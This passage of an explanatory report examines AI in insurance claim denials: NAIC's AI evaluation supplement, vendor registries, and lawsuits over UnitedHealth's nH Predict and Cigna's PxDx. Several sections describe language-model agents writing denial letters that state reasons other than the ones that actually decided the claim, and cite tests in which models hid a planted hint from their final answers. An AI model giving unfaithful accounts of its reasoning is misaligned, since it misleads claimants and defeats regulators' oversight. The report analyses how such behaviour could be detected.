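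If appeals become almost effortless to write, people will probably appeal more weak cases, and overturn rates will fall even if insurers decide claims as before. An insurer could then present the fall as an improvement in its decisions.

These letters are also limited by the notices they answer. For the knee patient, the software would produce a referenced argument that she had improved, without mentioning the 16-visit estimate.

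### The NAIC's bulletin and questionnaire

State insurance departments examine insurers regularly. In a market conduct examination, they check how a company treats its customers, often by comparing a sample of claim files with the state's rules. In a financial examination, they check whether the company can pay its future claims.

Many states use a bulletin that the NAIC adopted in December 2023 as their starting point for AI. It is guidance, not a model law or regulation, according to Hilton (2025) in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. It covers how insurers should use AI under existing laws on market conduct, corporate governance and unfair trade practices, and calls for them to keep a written programme for controlling AI systems, including ones they buy. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it, according to Mills (2026) in *NAIC AI Systems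 Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*.

The NAIC then wrote questionnaires to help examiners check how insurers use AI. It first called them the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, but by August 2026 had renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about their purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). The supplement does not rate or certify insurers, so they cannot pass or fail it.

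A pilot in 12 states began in March and was due to run through September (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). The states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some added the questions to examinations already planned, and others sent them as a separate survey. Partway through, some states had not sent any because they were waiting for their next examination (NAIC minutes, 2026). By March the pilots had mostly covered property, car and life insurers (Alston & Bird, 2026), although most laws requiring human review of denials concern health insurance.

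Draft 5.0, which NAIC (2026) regulators discussed on August 31, has four parts.

| Part | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each area, such as claims, fraud and utilization review; how many models directly affect consumers, with generative and agentic models counted separately; a list of models with their risk levels |
| B | Its AI programme, including who runs it, how it tests systems, whether it tracks complaints about them, and how it makes models that recommend or make decisions explainable |
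| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its version, vendor, purpose, limitations and latest test, and whether it decides, advises or only informs |
| D | The types of data the models use, such as crime statistics, location or social media, and who supplied them |

In part B, insurers must also describe how they find and fix errors in systems that affect consumers, whether a human is involved, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the systems. The explainability question is new in this draft. In part C, each insurer sets its own criteria for what counts as high risk.

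The software that writes denial notices could escape much of this. Models that advise on claim denials count as having a "direct consumer impact", but the definition applies less to administrative tools that do not affect the outcome for a particular customer. Voltaire's software drafts claims letters from reasons that an adjuster supplies, and its chief executive writes in Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) that each insurer would determine whether its use of the product has direct consumer impact. An insurer could reasonably decide that it doesn't. But if a letter-writing agent also chooses the reasons, the same answer would hide the software that matters most to the claimant.

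### What insurers objected to

Before the pilot began, trade groups for life, health, property and other insurers complained in a joint letter of December 5, 2025 that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no defined duration, and apparently let regulators penalise a company for negative findings. They wanted companies to be free to decline, and regulators to use the answers only to improve the questionnaire.

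The worry about penalties is understandable, because a company that expects punishment will answer as vaguely as it can. But a voluntary pilot would have the same selection problem as appeals. The insurers with the best records would be the most likely to join, so regulators would learn little about the others.

In July 2026 the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) asked the NAIC to exclude simple statistical models, such as generalized linear models, in which a formula gives the effect of each factor. The ACLI has a point about explanations, because an insurer can derive an applicant's reason codes from the arithmetic that produces the score. But a simple formula can still discriminate unfairly, and the regulators kept these models in draft 5.0, in a separate column. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported the pilot's wider scope in September.

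ACLI had more success on two other points. The draft allows regulators to accept answers that an insurer has already given to another state, and its list of activities omits legal and compliance work. ACLI also wanted to delete part D, which it considered burdensome, but the regulators kept it.

After draft 5.0, the working group planned another draft and then a vote on version 7.0 at its autumn meeting, scheduled for November 14–17 in Dallas (NAIC, *2026 Fall National Meeting*, 2026). Even if that version were adopted, no state would have to use it, because its four parts are optional. Individual states can go further. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed requiring ongoing tests of AI in underwriting and claims, and a way to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

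### A register of vendors

Insurers buy many of their models from vendors, over which insurance regulators generally have little direct power. The NAIC has proposed a registry of companies that supply AI models and data to insurers. According to Alston & Bird, registration would not be a licence, and insurers would still have to check their own vendors. Regulators were still discussing revisions in March 2026, writes Silverstein, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner.

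For denials, a registry would be most useful after someone had found a fault, because registration would not itself reveal one. Suppose an examiner discovers that a vendor's claims agent tends to refuse a claim when the file mentions earlier ones, as in the burst pipe example. With a registry, she could identify the vendor and ask regulators elsewhere to check its other customers. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, warned the NAIC in August that many insurers may rely on the same vendors, so one weakness could affect many companies at once.

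### Would any of this catch an unfaithful reason?

Suppose the insurer in the burst pipe example had skipped its tests and sent the notice blaming gradual seepage. The homeowner gets a new letter from the plumber saying the water escaped suddenly, and appeals. If the insurer runs the same agent on the new file, the agent will probably deny the claim again, because the plumber's account hardly affected its first decision. She cannot challenge the note about her earlier claims because she cannot see it.

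The notice gives the wrong reason for denying her claim, but an examiner who pulls her file finds that it went out on time, cites a real exclusion and quotes the plumber's first report correctly. The insurer's answers in the supplement are also accurate. They list the agent, its version and the date of its last test, and they answer the explainability question by saying that the agent gives written reasons with citations.

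These checks mostly find missing paperwork. That is useful, as the blank letters in Medicare's WISeR trial showed, and may even be the more urgent job for now. Imsirovic told the regulators that when he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He said they usually tell him this in conversation and that he had seen little documentation. He also said that agents were mostly still in early pilots. He suggested asking companies for an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This is better than asking whether a person was present, although it reveals only errors that someone noticed.

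Examiners could look for unfaithful reasons under their existing powers, since each state may add its own questions. The easiest method is to compare a model's stored reasoning with the denial letter. In Young's tests, models often acknowledged a planted hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer, so an examiner with both texts might find many omissions. The comparison is possible only if the vendor discloses the reasoning and the insurer keeps it.

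An examiner could also study repeat refusals, even at an insurer that uses no AI. When a claimant fixes the problem cited in the denial notice, the insurer should usually pay. If it often refuses again on a new ground, either the first grounds were not the real ones or the insurer left out grounds it already had.

The most reliable method is to rerun a random sample of denials. If one denial in 20 rested on something the notice did not mention, a sample of 60 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The examiner could run each file 20 times as it stood and 20 times without the material the notice did not cite, for 2,400 runs in total. A changed result would be grounds to question the insurer but would not prove the notice false, because some of the removed material, such as photographs, may support the stated reason. The insurer would need to have kept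 the original files and the exact version of the model. The draft supplement includes a question about the version number, but none about whether the insurer could rerun an old decision.

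## Court cases over automated denials

Claimants, like examiners, need an insurer's internal records to find out what decided a case, and their best chance of getting them is usually through discovery in a lawsuit. Patients have brought class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, against UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana over software that they say decided their claims. In the UnitedHealth and Cigna cases, judges have so far ruled on which legal claims can continue and what evidence the patients can have, but not on whether either insurer did what the patients allege. The court papers describe software that makes estimates or matches codes, not language-model agents.

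### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken of Wisconsin was hospitalized in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. His private Medicare plan, from a UnitedHealth company, later stopped paying for his care while he was recovering, and appeals on his behalf failed. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns nH Predict, naviHealth software that compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will need in a skilled nursing facility. The patients allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to dismiss staff who did not follow them. According to FindLaw, they say that staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four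 hours, so staff could not add even one day if the target applied to each patient. They would have more room if it applied to an employee's average across many patients.

UnitedHealth denies these allegations. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care. The company says about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether Medicare's criteria cover a longer stay, one of about 122 doctors decides the case without relying on nH Predict.

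The same document acknowledges one way the software could influence denials. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. If the estimate is 17 days, a coordinator might schedule a review for around day 17 and refer the case to a doctor. Even if the doctor judged the case independently, the estimate would have helped determine when the review took place. UnitedHealth says the coordinator makes the final decision on the date.

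UnitedHealth has also either clarified or changed its position on nH Predict. In a 2025 ruling, the judge wrote that the company "denies any use of nH Predict", citing a footnote in one of its 2024 filings. The 2026 document describes regular use by coordinators, who stopped using the tool in prior authorization in May 2023. The earlier denial may have concerned only coverage decisions.

#### What UnitedHealth's patients were told

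When Medicare coverage of a nursing stay is about to end, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, whose content CMS regulates. Patients receive a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, only if they appeal. A patient who goes home without appealing may never see the detailed reasons, let alone an estimate that helped set the date of the review.

In its coverage documents, UnitedHealth also promises that if it refuses a request, it will send "a written statement that explains why we said no". The patients argue that the documents go further and require an accurate list of all the bases for a denial. UnitedHealth replies that they have not pointed to a provision that says so.

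### The 90% "error rate"

The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", the most quoted figure in the case, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. In the amended complaint, the patients alleged that more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal, along with more than 80% of denied prior authorization requests. Those are success rates for appeals, and they may not match the error rate across all denials because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

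Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 0.2% of them, and 90% of the appeals succeed. That makes 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, we would know only that 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right. The other 99,800 could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The two figures may not describe the same patients. Healthcare Dive traces the 0.2% to a KFF analysis of denials in 2021, apparently KFF's study of individual marketplace plans. Medicare Advantage patients appeal prior authorization denials far more often, as the KFF figures described earlier show. UnitedHealth denies the allegations about reversal rates, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) adds that the 90% figure appears to draw on data for the whole Medicare Advantage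 market. If so, that figure includes plans that never used nH Predict.

A reversed denial doesn't necessarily mean the prediction was wrong. If nH Predict estimates 17 days for patients like Lokken and they stay 17 days on average, the estimate is accurate for the group, but ending coverage on day 17 would be wrong for a patient who needs 25. The allegation that UnitedHealth treated an average as a limit is more serious than the alleged 90% error rate and doesn't depend on it.

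### Why only the contract claims survived

Medicare patients normally have to finish a four-level appeals process before they can go to court, and none of the patients suing UnitedHealth had done so. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* issued on February 13, 2025. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the end so that no case became ready for court. Taking these allegations as true, as judges do at this stage, Tunheim found that finishing the process was practically impossible.

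Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare standards override state law on the same subject. The dismissed claims were for unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, and violations of Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes. Deciding the bad faith claim, for instance, would have required the court to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and Medicare already regulates how plans make coverage decisions.

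The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents say that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care, and don't mention AI. The court can compare that sentence with what happened without deciding what Medicare requires. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the terms in those documents.

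The 90% figure now matters much less than it did when the case began. UnitedHealth broke this promise if software, rather than doctors, really made the decisions, regardless of how often those decisions were wrong.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to address first only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. Magistrate judge Shannon Elkins, who handles the exchange of evidence, refused in September 2025 to split the case this way. The patients then asked for much more evidence. Elkins granted part of their request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9.

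| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and who built it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
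| Oversight | Records of its AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the board's members | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
| Money | Savings it expected on post-acute care, including from buying naviHealth | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Government investigations | Those into its use of AI or its handling of post-acute claims | Those into unrelated matters |

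The staff records could settle the dispute over the 1% target, because if managers enforced the target, it should appear in evaluations or disciplinary files. The records go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth began using the tool, so the patients can also see whether the incentives changed afterward.

Elkins allowed the earlier documents partly because of a Senate investigation. She wrote that the investigation found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger evidence than the 90% figure, but it does not separate the software's effect from that of other changes. UnitedHealth says naviHealth took over managing these stays in July 2019, the month the tool came into use, so staff and procedures changed at the same time.

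A cleaner comparison might come from May 2023, when coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization but naviHealth continued to review the requests. A sharp fall in denials that summer would suggest that the tool had influenced decisions, although the company may have changed other things too. The patients could make this comparison without the source code.

Refusing access to the source code makes sense in a case about who made the decision. It would be a larger obstacle in a case about whether the stated reasons were the real ones, because an expert would need the working software or its rules to run a counterfactual test. In *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, Chipman and Graham (2026), two lawyers at a firm that advises insurers, read the order as a sign that courts may protect technical material but not records of how a company uses and supervises it. They also advise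 insurers to make sure that their workflows match what their policies promise.

#### The dispute over damages

The patients say they paid for insurance in which clinicians would make the decisions and received something worth less. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence to this theory, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from recovering damages for overpaying when a regulator approved the price. In their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier and that UnitedHealth had known their theory from the start.

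Elkins allowed the new defence on September 1 and gave the patients until October 14 to disclose their expert witnesses, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). If the defence succeeds, the patients could prove that UnitedHealth broke its promise and still recover nothing for the premiums they overpaid. In its answer on September 4, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. Georgetown Law lists 49 major filings in the case, the last of which is a scheduling order dated September 18.

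### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the procedure on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna covers it. It is much simpler than nH Predict, since it makes no prediction about the patient. The patients in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* allege that the system let Cigna's doctors refuse payments in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files.

The plaintiffs suing Cigna rely on figures that the news organisation ProPublica published in March 2023. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors allegedly used an automated system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. The average could be misleading if doctors signed off claims in batches. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a batch of 500 would also average 1.2 seconds per claim, though ten minutes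 is still too short to open 500 files.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies the allegations and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It calls PxDx a claim review process that helps it pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments. It admits using the process to determine whether some services are medically necessary. Whether PxDx is called an algorithm makes little practical difference, because the question before the court is whether a doctor made that determination.

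#### "Pushes the button"

Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* was filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California on March 31, 2025. The patients, who had coverage through employer plans, said that Cigna's policies promised decisions on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that its medical directors did make these decisions, since they used PxDx to issue the denials.

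Drozd rejected this. He found that even if the plans gave Cigna broad discretion to interpret their terms, it could not read that promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let two of the three types of claim go ahead for at least some of the patients. In one, under ERISA, the patients allege that Cigna breached its duty to the plan's members. In the other, they use California's ban on unfair business practices to enforce a state law that allows only licensed health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary.

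Drozd dismissed the third type of claim, a direct one for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. The case can therefore continue without anyone showing that a particular denial was wrong. The main remedy he discussed was an order requiring Cigna to change how it handles claims.

The button test is easy to apply to a 1.2-second review, but it will be harder to apply to a doctor who spends four minutes reading an agent's summary and then agrees with it. Drozd did not set a minimum amount of review. He noted that on the alleged figures a doctor could not even oversee the algorithm, so he seems to have wanted some real examination of the claim.

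#### What Cigna's letters disclosed

Julie Kessel, a medical officer at Cigna, told the court that every denial by the company's PxDx software produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, listing the services billed, the diagnosis codes and the Cigna coverage policy used. Cigna had no such letters for Suzanne Kisting-Leung and two other patients, and Judge Drozd accepted this as evidence that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. The patients argued that Cigna routinely hid its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict Kessel, and they lost the parts of their case that concerned the software.

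When a matching system denies a claim, a letter with those details is close to a complete and faithful explanation. If the software refused a scan because the diagnosis code did not fit the coverage policy, the denial resulted from the procedure, the code and the policy. A doctor who had entered the wrong code could see the mistake and correct it. The letter would still mislead a patient who assumed from Cigna's policies that a medical director had considered her case.

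Another patient, Randall Rentsch, said he learned from a 2016 letter that PxDx had processed his claim, but did not know what that meant until he read ProPublica's article seven years later. Drozd held that the letter should have alerted him, so his claim under California law was too late. The ERISA claim survived because its three-year limit starts only when a person actually knows of the breach. Cigna now denies sending the letter. On Drozd's reasoning, an insurer that names its software in a notice can start the time limit on some claims against it, even if the patient does not recognize the name.

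#### Where the Cigna cases stand

Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August. Lawyers began questioning its witnesses under oath in April. The remaining plaintiffs are Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs request class certification by October 29, 2026, and that the last written arguments on it be due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

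A second class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut. The lawyers in both cases search the same employees' documents with the same search terms, and they agreed to question each Cigna witness only once. The evidence should therefore be much the same, but the two judges could reach different conclusions.

### Humana

*Barrows v. Humana*, in Kentucky, also concerns nH Predict, which naviHealth supplied to insurers other than UnitedHealth. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients say they are challenging Humana's process for deciding claims, "not the denial of any individual claim". They repeat the figure that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Humana filed its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) in September of that year. By then JoAnne Barrows, the first named plaintiff, had died, and her estate had replaced her.

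Patients who challenge an insurer's process for denying claims don't have to argue over each patient's medical need, but some rules about individual claims can still apply. In the UnitedHealth case, Judge Tunheim decided that the patients' complaint about the process still arose from denials of benefits, so they had to follow the Medicare appeals rules unless he waived them.

### Claims about the reasons themselves

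In the UnitedHealth and Cigna cases, the claims that judges have allowed to continue depend mainly on who made the decision. The Cigna case relies on both the insurer's own promise and a state law about who may deny care. The patients also raised the reasons for their denials, with less success.

| Duty that the patients cited | Case | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's law on prompt and sufficient notice of a denial | UnitedHealth | Dismissed, because Medicare has its own rules on notices |
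| A promise in the coverage documents to explain denials in writing | UnitedHealth | Part of the contract claim, but UnitedHealth says none of the disputed evidence requests relate to it |
| California's requirement of "true and correct reasons", as the patients describe it | Cigna | Drozd did not decide it, because the claim could continue on another ground |

Suing over who decided a claim has practical advantages over challenging the stated reason for a denial. An insurer makes the same promise about who decides claims to every member, so one set of evidence could prove the case for thousands of people, while the reasons for denials differ from patient to patient. A patient can also read that promise in her policy, but the insurer holds the evidence that a stated reason was false.

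The weakness of this approach is that an insurer can rewrite the promise. If UnitedHealth's documents said that clinicians decide "with the help of software", the Minnesota patients would have a much harder case. An insurer can follow Chipman and Graham's advice to match workflows to policy wording by changing either the workflows or the wording. New wording would not help Cigna against the California law, and Medicare's rules would still prevent a plan from relying on a prediction alone. But members of Medicare plans can't easily enforce those rules themselves, as the five dismissed claims show.

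Even if patients won their argument about who made the decision, many denial letters would still misstate the reason. For example, a doctor might refuse a longer stay because she thinks the patient is not trying hard enough in therapy, and an agent might then write a letter that cites the patient's walking distance instead. Because a physician made the decision, the insurer would have kept its promise and satisfied California's rule, even though the letter did not give her reason.

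The promise to explain "why we said no" might cover that letter, because in ordinary English the phrase means the actual cause of the refusal. The same reading would help a nursing patient who could show that nH Predict's estimate ended her coverage, since a written statement that omitted the estimate would not explain why her coverage ended. The Minnesota court has not ruled on this point, and UnitedHealth would probably answer that CMS prescribes the content of its notices.

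### Home insurance and language-model agents

Medicare's override of state law doesn't protect home and car insurers, so their customers may be able to get evidence that the UnitedHealth patients could not. Elkins refused the patients the data behind nH Predict because it was not relevant to a contract claim about who decides claims. If a homeowner can sue for bad faith, the court has to ask whether the insurer handled the claim reasonably, and how the insurer built or tuned its software is directly relevant to that question. Lawyers at Cohen Ziffer recommend asking for AI training data because software designed to optimise payouts may support a claim of bad faith, according to Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*. Insurers will object that the data are trade secrets, and the slow progress of *Huskey v. State Farm* suggests that such disputes can take years.

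In a lawsuit over a claim that an agent denied, the most useful evidence would be the instructions the insurer gave the agent, the messages it exchanged with other agents, and its output on the claimant's file. The source code would be much less useful. A jury would learn more about the insurer's intentions from an instruction to "look for applicable exclusions before recommending payment" than from the millions of numbers inside the model.

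Both claimants and insurers could cite Elkins's order in a dispute over whether an insurer must disclose its agent's instructions. She made UnitedHealth produce its training materials and procedures for staff, and instructions to an agent are procedures written in plain English. But she let it withhold the "rules" that nH Predict is based on, and an insurer could argue that an agent's instructions are such rules. I think the claimant has the better argument where the agent does work that an adjuster used to do, because a court would not normally let an insurer withhold the instructions it gave an adjuster on how to decide the claim in dispute.
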